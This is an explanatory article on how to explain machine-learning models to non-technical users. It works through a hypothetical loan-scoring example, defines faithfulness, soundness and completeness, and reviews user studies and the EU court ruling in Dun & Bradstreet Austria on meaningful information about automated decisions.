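# Explaining AI models to non-technical users: how much detail helps, and how people misread explanations

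## What can an explanation of a model tell a lay reader?

An explanation of an AI model describes how the model arrives at its outputs, in a form a person can read. A bank may list the main reasons for turning an applicant down. A music service may say under a song why it was recommended, and a chatbot may write out its reasoning step by step before it answers (*reasoning text*). Most such models come from machine learning, in which a program derives the rule for producing outputs from past data instead of a person writing it. That rule can contain millions of numbers, and nobody can understand it by reading them. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to make these systems understandable. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that many of its methods began as aids for developers inspecting their own models, so it is often unclear how well they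 work for anyone else.

A *lay user* is a person with no training in machine learning who uses an AI system or is affected by its outputs. Training in other fields doesn't matter, so a surgeon reading a risk score is a lay user, and so is a judge. What lay users want from an explanation depends a good deal on how they encounter the system.

### What different lay users want to know

Some lay readers are the subject of an automated decision. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The firm told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*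 (2025).

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three things a person affected by an automated decision may want from an explanation: to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to find out what would have to change for a better result next time. The person may also want to know how the system treats other people. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) gives the example of whether a system discriminates against certain groups, which an explanation of a single decision can't settle.

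Everyday users of a recommender seldom have a decision to contest, but they may want to correct its mistakes. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) is about people who want to do this with a music recommender. They need some idea of how it picks songs before they can see what to correct, but they have little time or interest for reading about it.

Explanations also serve workers who use a model's advice, such as a doctor with a risk score for a patient. These workers have to decide how much to rely on the model, and they risk *overreliance*, which means accepting its output when it is wrong. Liao and Varshney point out that a doctor needs an overview when the system is new, but needs the reasons behind one patient's score during treatment. Workers also ask for information from outside the model. One doctor in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable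 AI* (2026) wanted to see the cost of medications next to the AI's output, to judge whether patients could afford the treatment.

Liao and collaborators interviewed 20 designers, collected more than 50 questions that users ask AI systems, and sorted the questions into nine kinds. Six are about how the model works: how it works in general, why it gave this output, why it didn't give another, how to get another, what could change without altering the output, and what would happen if an input changed. The other three are about how well the model performs, what data it learned from, and what its output is good for.

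### One loan decision, four explanations

A hypothetical lender shows which explanation answers which question. The lender scores applicants on two inputs, years of on-time payment and number of open loans, and approves everyone who scores above 50. One applicant, with 3 years and 4 loans, scores 32, so the lender refuses them. It could send any of the following explanations.

| Explanation | What the applicant receives |
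|---|---|
| Full rule | Start at 30. Add 4 for each year of on-time payment, up to 5 years. Then adjust for open loans: 0 loans −5, 1 loan 0, 2 loans +5, 3 loans 0, 4 loans −10, 5 loans −15. Approval needs more than 50. |
| Local feature importance | Compared with a typical applicant (5 years, 2 loans, score 55): years −8, loans −15. |
| Counterfactual explanation | With 4 years and 2 loans you would have scored 51, and we would have approved you. |
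| ICE curve for loans | Your score with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 loans: 37, 42, 47, 42, 32, 27. |

All four are true, but they are not interchangeable.

With the full rule, the applicant can check the arithmetic (30 + 12 − 10 = 32) and work out any other case. A patient reader could also find that the rule approves only people with exactly 2 loans and at least 4 years, which the lender may never have noticed. Even 5 years with 1 or 3 loans scores only 50, and approval requires a score above 50. But the rule doesn't show how often the score is wrong, what data the lender used to build it, or why two loans should score higher than none.

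The example is also unusual because its rule fits on a few lines, and even a short formula may not be enough of an explanation. In the Austrian dispute, a court-appointed expert thought the woman should receive the mathematical formula and her value on every factor, among other things. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, instead emphasizes that she must be able to understand which of her data the firm used and how. Giving her only an algorithm is not concise or intelligible enough, but it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

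*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, cites four obstacles listed by the computer scientist Ed Felten: an algorithm may be confidential, too complex, unreasonable or unjust. Printing the rule removes the confidentiality, but the reader may still find the rule too complex, and it may still be unreasonable or unjust.

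*Feature importance* is a score for how much each input counted. The chart in the example splits the 23-point gap between this applicant's score and the typical applicant's into 8 points for years and 15 for loans. A common way to make the split is the Shapley value, from game theory. The method starts with the typical applicant, switches the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values, records how much the score changes at each switch, and averages each input's changes over every possible order. In this example, the order makes no difference. Years lowers the score by 8 points and loans by 15, whether years is switched first (55 to 47 to 32) or loans is (55 to 40 to 32).

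The chart therefore explains why the score is 32 rather than 55. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that all such explanations are comparisons with some reference. A different reference gives different numbers and can change their signs. Compared with an applicant who has no years and 5 loans and scores 15, the same person gets +12 for years and +5 for loans, though neither the model nor the person has changed. *Do not explain without context* (2021) constructs a credit example in which the numbers also depend on the reference, and recommends a comparison with people who repaid if the customer wants to know how to get the credit. The model's average output is a popular default reference, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects that there may be no possible case with that output.

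The choice matters legally in the United States, where lenders must list the "principal reasons" for refusing credit but need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, report that the official interpretation gives two example benchmarks: the averages for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and those for all applicants. They favour a reference close to the passing score, because the notice should show people where they fell short. For the invented lender, that reference could be someone with 4 years and 2 loans, and the chart would then show −4 for years and −15 for loans.

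Whichever reference it uses, the chart does not show the applicant what to do. From "loans −15" the applicant cannot tell that closing two loans would add 15 points and closing all four only 5. When inputs interact, dividing their joint effect between them can also obscure the most useful change. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the two interacting inputs, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the score by the full 4. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

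Wachter and colleagues define a *counterfactual explanation* as a statement that different values for certain inputs, with everything else constant, would have produced a different score. Ideally, the change to the inputs is as small as possible. For an applicant who means to try again, one more year and two fewer loans is probably the most useful thing on the list. But it describes only one combination of inputs. It doesn't show that 4 years and 1 loan would score 46, a refusal, or which input matters more. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) uses the second omission to illustrate how a true explanation can mislead.

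A counterfactual also leaves out practicalities. By the time the applicant has made a year of payments, the lender may have a new model, and closing the loans may affect other parts of the applicant's life. Wachter and colleagues concede that the closest alternative is not always the most helpful, and suggest giving several that take into account what the person can change. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that explanations limited to technical details do not give credit applicants knowledge they can act on. That seems right for a bare list of contributions, but it is harder to defend for a counterfactual about inputs the person can control.

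An *ICE curve* (individual conditional expectation) follows one case while one input varies and the others stay fixed. This one peaks at 47, so the applicant learns that two loans is the best number and that no number of loans is enough without a longer payment record. The curve doesn't show the effect of more years, or whether other people's curves have the same shape. With this lender they do, and an applicant with 5 years gets the same curve 8 points higher. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013), which introduced these plots, shows that the curves run parallel like this when the input does not interact with the others. When it does interact, some people's curves can rise where others fall, and their average can look flat, which is why Goldstein and colleagues drew individual curves.

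### Terms for judging an explanation and its reader

The full rule is a *global explanation*, which describes how the model behaves over all cases. The importance chart, the counterfactual and the curve are *local explanations*, each about one output for one applicant. Feature importance can also be global, scoring how much an input counts in the model as a whole, and a bar chart doesn't make it obvious which version it shows. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) defines an explanation's *scope* as the limits of what a reader can validly conclude from it. *Over-interpretation* means drawing a conclusion about the model that falls outside that scope, such as taking the applicant's −15 as evidence that loans matter most for everyone.

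Kulesza and colleagues borrow two further terms from formal logic. *Soundness* is how accurately each statement in an explanation describes the system ("nothing but the truth"), and *completeness* is how much of the system the explanation describes ("the whole truth"). The counterfactual is entirely sound but very incomplete. "Fewer loans are better" is unsound, although it holds from five loans down to two. A designer can reduce either quality separately, making an explanation less complete by leaving parts out or less sound by describing a simpler model than the real one.

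Many explanations of complex models involve the second kind of loss. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one case and presents the formula's weights as feature importance. Near 4 loans, the formula's score would fall by roughly 7.5 points per loan. Extended to zero loans, the formula would give the applicant a score in the sixties, comfortably enough for approval, but the model's actual score there is 37.

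*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed, and *plausibility* is how convincing it sounds. "We refused you because your income is too low" would satisfy many people, but the invented lender's model has no income input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two, and suggest that the worst case may be a judge who relies on a convincing but unfaithful explanation of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with highlighted content words, but would learn nothing true about how the system works.

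A correctly calculated explanation can also mislead. Merrick and Taly describe a toy hiring model that recommends men and ignores everything else. In its original form, SHAP, the best-known Shapley method, gives equal credit of 0.05 each to being male and being a good lifter, because every good lifter in the invented pool is a man. A variant called KernelSHAP gives 0.10 to being male and nothing to lifting.

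Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any simplification loses something, and researchers do not agree on how to measure it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three published measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Measures can disagree when, for example, a model penalizes applicants for having either of two faults and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only one fault passes a test of whether that fault is enough for the penalty, but fails a test of whether removing it would remove the penalty. Calling an explanation faithful therefore does not specify which claim about the model someone has checked.

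A *mental model* is a person's picture of how a system works, used to predict what it will do. Kulesza and colleagues distinguish functional mental models, which are enough to use a system, from structural ones, which include how and why it works. An applicant who knows only that a better payment record helps has something close to a functional model.

*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict a model's outputs after seeing an explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, separate two tasks. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for a given input, such as an applicant with 5 years and 1 loan (50, a refusal). In counterfactual simulation, the person sees one case with its output and explanation, then predicts the output when the case changes, such as when the refused applicant has 3 loans. Someone with the ICE curve can read off the second answer,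 42, but cannot work out the first. These tasks measure *tested understanding*, which can differ from *perceived understanding*, or how well people say they understand.

A lender that wants to explain itself still has to decide whether to give the whole rule, one sentence, or a short version with more on request (*progressive disclosure*). It also needs to know what people will wrongly conclude from its explanation, even if every word is true, and it needs a way to tell whether they have understood, beyond asking them.

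## How much detail gives people an accurate picture of a system?

Lay users may not be able to follow a long explanation. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, tested this under favourable conditions, with a human teacher. They reasoned that if people couldn't learn how a recommender works from a tutor, nobody should expect them to learn it alone.

Researchers built an internet radio service called AuPair. A user named an artist, AuPair played similar music, and the user could correct it, for example by telling it to prefer garage rock or to avoid the 1980s. Of the 62 participants, only one reported any familiarity with computer science. Everyone got a 15-minute tutorial on using AuPair. Thirty, picked at random, got another 15 minutes on how it worked. They learned what AuPair could measure in a recording, where its descriptions of artists came from, and how it judged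 whether two artists were similar. It compared the words people used to describe them and gave distinctive words more weight. All the participants then used AuPair on their own for five days.

The test had six multiple-choice questions. In each, participants chose which of four actions would best achieve a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles. Confident answers counted for more, so scores could range from −24 (always sure and always wrong) to +24. The taught group scored significantly higher on the first day and again on the fifth, and neither group's average changed significantly in between. So the taught group retained what it had learned in 15 minutes, and the other group learned very little from five days of use.

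Using the system made the untaught group more confident, but their tested understanding still lagged behind the taught group's. On a 7-point scale, the untaught group's rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25, close to the taught group's 5.3.

The extra teaching didn't seem to burden anyone. The two groups reported similar mental effort, and the descriptions of AuPair as "confusing" and "overwhelming" came from the untaught participants. But the lesson closely matched the test. The researchers had planned the lesson by going through AuPair's controls and explaining how the system responds to each, and the test questions were about using those controls. A better understanding at the end of the study also didn't predict more satisfaction with the music.

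### Four mixes of soundness and completeness

A year later, Kulesza and colleagues used printed sheets instead of a teacher. They recruited 17 people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science, and played each of them up to eight songs that a recommender had chosen. After each song, a researcher asked why the participant thought the system had picked it.

The recommender first searched about 200,000 listeners on the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose taste was closest to the participant's, and took 20 artists from those 15 listeners. Then 100 decision trees voted on which of those artists' songs the participant would like. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions, in this case about properties of a song such as tempo and loudness. Each tree was trained on a different random selection of songs.

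Every participant received a full list of the song properties the system could use. The other sheets varied in soundness (how true each statement is) and completeness (how much of the system they describe).

| Group | Reason for each song | Similar listeners shown | System's confidence | Flowchart of the whole process | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes | 4 |
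| Medium on both | One simpler tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | Yes | No | 5 |
| Sound but incomplete | Sample of the real trees | 5 | No | No | 4 |
| Complete but unsound | A tree with a single question | 15 | Yes | Yes | 4 |

The researchers counted the correct statements each person made about the system, subtracted the incorrect ones, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The sound and complete group took three of the top four places, although the researchers had expected the medium sheets to do best and the fullest ones to overwhelm people. Most of the medium group scored near the bottom, and the sound but incomplete group also did badly. The complete but unsound group had the second-best average. The highest individual score was 8.4.

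Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. People in the two groups with complete sheets mentioned song features that the system used 5.5 times on average, and features it didn't use 4.6 times. In the other two groups the averages were 4.3 and 6.3, so these participants mentioned unused features more often than used ones. Sound sheets made almost no difference to these counts, and people who had them expressed uncertainty or a need for more information about twice as often (7.0 times per person, against 3.3). One participant with the sound but incomplete sheets said at the end that she was "still trying to grasp" them.

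The experiment can't fully separate the effects of soundness and completeness, though. Only one group had very unsound sheets, and that group also had the flowchart and all 15 listeners, which may be why it did well. No group had sheets that were both unsound and incomplete, so the experiment didn't test the one-sentence explanations that many commercial recommenders offer.

The scoring also helps explain the medium group's poor results. The researchers counted it as an error to say that the system followed a single path through one tree, but the medium sheet showed only one tree. A participant who accurately repeated the sheet could therefore lose a point, though anyone who said that several features worked together could still gain one. This seems fair as a measure of accuracy, since someone who believes an unsound explanation ends up with a wrong picture of the system. However, a low score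 doesn't necessarily mean that the participant was confused.

Participants also rated whether their explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important, and the two ratings added up to a trust score from 0 to 42. The three lowest scores came from the complete but unsound group, while most of the sound and complete group trusted their sheets highly. One person with the single-question trees couldn't see why the system kept going back to loudness "and not using energy, or like, anything else". Participants could sense that an explanation was flawed, but not whether it was inaccurate or incomplete. Their ratings for accuracy and for completeness differed by only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale, and the complete but unsound group rated its sheets as slightly more accurate than complete, when the reverse was true.

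All 17 participants, whichever sheets they had, at some point thought the recommender had information it lacked, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they had a complete list of its inputs. One woman had read the list several times and still asked whether the computer had access to the lyrics. The researcher wouldn't answer, so she read it again and said, "Oh right, so probably not then."

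With four or five people in a group, one talkative or musically knowledgeable person can shift the group's average a lot. If the sheets had made no difference, some group would take at least three of the top four places by luck about 12% of the time. That is too often to rule out luck, especially as the researchers had expected a different group to win. The study therefore gives a reason to doubt that medium detail is best, but it doesn't establish what is best or by how much. The finding about imaginary inputs is much firmer because it doesn't rest on comparing tiny groups. If fewer than about 84% of similar people made this mistake, the chance of all 17 participants making it would be under 5%.

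Even with nearly two hours and a researcher sitting with them, these participants mostly read the sheets about individual songs and artists and seldom looked at the flowchart. When they did refer to it, they described the process correctly half the time, a better rate than for any other sheet. Kulesza and colleagues suggest letting people start from a concrete reason and open the general account if they want it.

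### Showing the detail in steps

That idea is a form of progressive disclosure. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, arrived at it after seeing both short and detailed explanations mislead people. Their system, the E-meter, rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. It learned weights for 600 words from 6,249 short texts whose writers had rated their own mood, and it combines the weights of the words that appear in a text. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text. The other also coloured each word as the person typed, to show how the model had weighted it.

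Participants first watched a demonstration of both versions and expected the coloured one to be slightly more accurate (4.57 against 4.24 on average). They then wrote about an emotional experience with each. Afterwards, the 74 people in the analysis split evenly over which version they would rather use again. Thirteen found the colouring distracting, although a workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. Of those who preferred the plain gauge, 24% said they did so because it considered the context of their writing as a whole. Both versions actually ran the same word-by-word model, so seeing less of the system had led these people to think it was more sophisticated than it was.

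Springer and Whittaker found other misunderstandings of the coloured words when they had 12 students think aloud while using the E-meter. Several were puzzled that "I" counted as slightly negative and thought it was a mistake. It was not an error, and psychologists have linked frequent use of "I" to low mood. Four of the 12 thought the gauge contradicted the colours. One of them assumed that every word counted equally, so was confused to see mostly green words under a slightly negative rating, and only later worked out that "upset" outweighed the rest.

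Springer and Whittaker propose showing only the rating at first, with a button for asking how the system calculated it. The first press would bring up a one-sentence explanation that the rating comes from positive and negative word weights. The second would show the few words that mattered most, and further presses would add the remaining words and information about the training data. They got the idea from a student who had already opened the coloured words and tried to click again, hoping for "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does". They did not test the design. A drawback is that anyone who never presses the button would see only the plain gauge, the version that some people overrated.

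In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) tested how 32 participants responded to explanations of the data an AI system had learned from. The explanations covered who collected the data and why, what it contains, and what uses it suits. Participants saw summary or detailed versions, either all at once or in steps they opened on demand, and then assessed AI systems. The detailed versions raised perceived trust, fairness and understanding, and participants preferred them even though they took more mental effort. Opening the explanations in steps did not effectively reduce that effort, but it did increase people's sense of having learned something.

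An undated project summary on Anik's website, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, reports that detail given in steps took no more effort than a summary and that users preferred summaries. Both claims conflict with the published abstract, which is the better guide to the results.

The experiment does not settle whether detail made people's picture of the system more accurate. The researchers asked participants for the system's strengths and weaknesses and checked their answers. *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, a workshop paper by Anik and Bunt (2026), concedes that this is a limited measure, because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. Anik and Bunt also saw participants read some parts of the detailed explanations and skip others, and they warn that a long explanation could make people think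 they understand more than they do. Mental effort was moderate, averaging 3.5 on a 7-point scale even for the detailed versions. Too much information can still do harm when people have to catch a model's mistakes, but nobody in this study had a consequential decision to make.

### More detail can lower trust

Designers often hear that a medium amount of transparency is best. One source of that advice is *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016), which reports an experiment with 103 people on an online course. Each had written an essay that other students graded, and an algorithm then adjusted the grades for harsh, lenient and careless graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned learners one of three explanations to see with their final grade, then averaged their answers to four questions into a trust score from 0 to 6. The table gives separate results for learners whose final grade was more than two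 points below the one they had given themselves and for everyone else.

| What the learner saw | Trust, grade lower than expected | Trust, grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low: final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium: grade and how the algorithm adjusts it | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High: the same, plus the individual grades before and after adjustment | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system significantly less than satisfied ones when given the low or high explanation, but this gap disappeared with the medium explanation. The amount of explanation had no detectable effect on trust among learners who got roughly the grade they expected.

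This is evidence about trust, and it doesn't show that anyone in the medium group had a more accurate picture. The medium group rated their understanding of the grading higher than the high group did, but Kizilcec didn't test it. The medium text referred to "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which can't have meant much to most readers. It also said that the procedure corrected for harsh graders, and Kizilcec thinks this description of the method as fair may have been necessary for the good result. The low explanation told learners that their grade was simply the one their peers had given them, which wasn't quite true because the grades had been adjusted.

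A fall in trust can also be reasonable. Someone who sees that the individual grades vary widely has learned something real about peer grading. Kizilcec suggests that the raw numbers either confused people or drew their attention back to a disappointing result, but we can't tell which from the experiment. It had only 103 people across six groups, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone bases a design on it.

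### Letting people steer the explanation

A designer could let users control what the explanation shows instead of fixing the amount of detail. Some earlier experiments found that interactive explanations improve understanding, but Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* that the interactive version often also gave people more information. They tried to keep the available information equal between versions.

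The 64 participants had half an hour to work out which of five inputs, labelled A to E, affected a yes-or-no outcome. Only A, B and C did. The labels were meaningless so that nobody could guess the answer from what they knew about loans or medicine. Participants picked from ten cases and could press a button as often as they liked to get ten counterfactual explanations at a time. One group got explanations with fixed settings. For another, the program randomly varied which inputs the counterfactuals tended to change. The third group controlled this with sliders and could exclude an input.

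The slider group opened cases and requested explanations about twice as often as the fixed group (124 times against 63 on average). But it did not score higher on a test of which inputs mattered and what the model would do with new cases. The fixed, random and slider groups averaged 7.7, 7.7 and 7.4 out of 10, with no significant difference. The slider group also reported the most frustration and rated its own understanding at 3.05 out of 7, against 4.27 in the fixed group.

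The sliders may have shown no measurable benefit partly because the problem was easy. Everyone scored fairly high, which left little room for improvement, and groups of about 21 were too small to detect a modest benefit. The participants were also students of technical subjects, 30 of them in computer science, and training probably changes how much detail a person can use, so the results may not apply to lay users. Still, if technical students found the sliders frustrating and gained nothing measurable from them, a refused loan applicant would probably not find them easy to use.

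### The legal standard for a lay reader

A company in the EU can't rely on experiments alone to decide how much detail to give. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The Austrian phone customer relied on this right, and the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide how much information it entitled her to.

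The expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted her to receive the formula, her own values, and the ranges within which different data count the same. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores that the firm had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

The Court of Justice chose a more general standard, under which the firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the woman's data to reach the result, in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The firm must give an explanation even if its system is complicated. An explanation can also have too little detail. An Austrian court had already found it insufficient to tell the woman that certain data about her had equal weight.

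The judges based the standard on the explanation's purpose. The GDPR lets people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons. By that standard, the right amount of detail is whatever enables someone to dispute the result, which none of the experiments above measured. The Court left it to the Vienna court to decide whether telling her how different data would have changed the result would be enough. For the hypothetical lender with two inputs, a notice that names both and shows how other values would have changed the score would probably come close to meeting the standard.

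The words "actually applied" require what the music experiment called soundness. Soundness matters in this dispute because the information the firm gave the woman suggested that her credit was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. If the Vienna court confirms this mismatch, the firm has to explain the assessment that led to the refusal.

The judgment requires an explanation to cover all the relevant information about the procedure and principles, and also to be concise. The music listeners with the best understanding had several sheets of paper and plenty of time, so a concise notice may not give people as accurate a picture. A short explanation with optional further detail might meet both requirements. The Court did not discuss that option, but it objected to a formula as the whole explanation, so including one in the optional detail seems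 permissible.

The firm had also argued that its trade secrets allowed it to withhold further details. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person gets to see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

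## Does seeing how a model works help people catch its mistakes?

To dispute a decision, a person has to find something wrong with it, and a worker who relies on a model has to notice when its advice is bad. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) found that seeing how a model works made people worse at catching its mistakes. They had expected it to help when they designed the first of their four experiments, which involved 3,800 lay users in total.

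### Apartment prices with the formula shown or hidden

Participants recruited online in the United States estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. They saw eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, floor area, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Most also had help from a model, a simple formula. One version used only two of the facts, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracting $260,000. Another version used all eight.

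The researchers randomly assigned people to see the two-feature or the eight-feature version, with the dollar amounts (the formula's coefficients) either visible or hidden. When the amounts were hidden, the screen showed only which facts went into a box labelled "model". A fifth group had no model. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price. The four groups with a model therefore got the same advice, and any difference in their behaviour had to come from how the model looked.

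Participants practiced on ten apartments, seeing the real price of each, and then went through twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers used these answers to measure how well people could guess the model's predictions, how closely they followed the model when that was a good idea, and how far they corrected it when it was badly wrong. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

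People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. Their advantage over the other three groups was large, about 0.9 standard deviations when converted from the published test statistics. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, and their guesses were off by an average of $129,000 more than those of the two-feature group. Showing the coefficients therefore made the model easier to predict when there were two, but harder when there were eight.

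Being better able to predict the model's output didn't lead people to follow it more. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's price instead of adjusting it, but those who saw the two-feature formula departed from it about as much as those given an eight-feature model whose formula was hidden. In the first experiment, the two-feature group said they were slightly more confident in the model (a quarter of a point on a 5-point scale), but their estimates didn't reflect this. The average error in participants' own estimates differed by at most $16,000 between the four groups, or about 1% of the average price.

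To test whether people could correct the model, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula valued it at $1.5 million because it added value for each bathroom, even when the layout made little sense. People who could see the formula's coefficients stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. Those who saw two coefficients gave an average estimate of $1.48 million, barely below the formula's price.

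The table shows how this gap varied across the experiments, in standard deviations again converted from the test statistics. A positive number means that people who couldn't see the model's coefficients corrected it more.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Gap for the 726-square-foot apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices and fees at a tenth of the New York level | 0.34 |
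| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment themselves before seeing the model | 0.01 |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's price first | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | The same, plus a message that the layout was unusual | 0.00 |

These effects are small to moderate. With a gap of 0.19 to 0.37, a random person from the hidden group would correct the model more than a random person from the visible group about 55% to 60% of the time. For someone choosing between the two displays, the direction of the effect matters more than its size, because designers usually justify showing the workings by saying it helps people find errors.

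The result also depends heavily on invented apartments, which have no true price. The first two experiments included one real apartment, which gave mixed evidence. It had an odd layout of one bedroom and two bathrooms, and it had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. People who could see the model's coefficients didn't stay significantly closer to the model's price, although their estimates were further from the sale price. All four groups with a model priced the apartment less accurately than people who had no model.

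### Is information overload the reason?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients on the screen overloaded people's visual attention, making them less likely to notice that the apartment itself was strange.

The researchers thought a second effect, anchoring, might also be involved. In the first two experiments, people could still see their guess of the model's price when they gave their final estimate. Those who knew the two-feature formula had accurately guessed the model's price, which was far too high. Those who couldn't see the coefficients had wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so their guesses were lower, and so were their final estimates.

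The third experiment was designed to measure *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the model's price after seeing it, as a share of the distance between the two. People therefore priced all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model. The gap in correcting the model disappeared, perhaps because people had already looked at each apartment properly.

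In a small pilot, people who had already seen the model at work on earlier apartments gave a first estimate for each new one just before seeing the model's price. Those shown the two-feature formula gave first estimates closer to the model's price, probably because they had picked up the formula and started using it themselves. If so, asking people for their own estimate first may not produce an independent view once they know how the model works.

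The third experiment also complicates the finding about how closely people follow the model. The planned comparison, between the visible two-feature formula and the hidden eight-feature one, again showed no significant difference. But across both versions, people who saw the coefficients moved further towards the model. Their average weight of advice was 0.64, compared with 0.55 in the group with two hidden coefficients, which had the lowest average.

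In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested the overload account directly. They used only the two-feature model and dropped the step in which people guessed the model's price, which removed that anchor. They also added a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a red warning above each invented apartment that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, with a request to take this into account.

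Without the message, people who could see the model's coefficients again corrected the model less, by 0.37 standard deviations for the larger apartment and 0.35 for the smaller. With the message, the gap was zero for the larger apartment and 0.16 for the smaller, and neither was statistically significant. The message also led people to correct the model more overall. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the message narrowed the gap for the larger apartment, but the narrowing for the smaller one could easily be due to chance.

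The experiment shows that the harm can occur without anchoring on a guess, and that drawing people's attention to the odd layout largely prevents it. That fits the overload account but doesn't establish it, since nobody tracked where participants looked or asked what they were thinking. The account doesn't fit easily with the fact that the two-feature formula put only three extra numbers on the screen. Nor does it fit easily with the first two experiments, where the group that saw two coefficients, rather than the group that saw eight, had the average estimate closest to the inflated price. Anchoring may explain this last result, because the two-coefficient group simulated the model best.

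Alternatively, the formula may have given people a reason to believe the price. Three bathrooms at $350,000 each account for more than a million dollars, and someone who can see that sum may stop wondering whether the total makes sense. A message calling the layout unusual would both redirect attention and weaken that reason, so the fourth experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

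Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose warning people about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding a model's workings until someone asks for them. They didn't test the last of these, a form of progressive disclosure. Warning people about unusual cases also requires a way to recognise them. The researchers suggest training a second model to do this, but in their experiment they already knew which apartments were unusual.

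### Knowing the formula and knowing that it is wrong

These results seem to conflict only partly with the music experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, in which people with the fullest explanations tended to have the most accurate mental models. That experiment measured what people could correctly say about the system. The closest equivalent here is guessing the price the model would predict, and people who saw the two-feature formula did that best. People who saw eight coefficients guessed poorly, which is harder to reconcile with the music results. But they had to apply a formula to a series of apartments on a web page, while the music listeners had a researcher beside them and plenty of time.

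Correcting the model takes different knowledge from predicting its output. A participant who predicts that the model will estimate $1.5 million understands how it works. To see that the estimate is wrong, they also need to know that a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment isn't worth $350,000, and to think of this when judging the price. Psychologists call this the broken leg problem, after an anecdote about a model that is very good at predicting whether people will go to the movies in a given week. Anyone who knows that a particular person has a leg in a full cast should ignore the model's prediction for that person, but they can't learn about the cast by studying the model.

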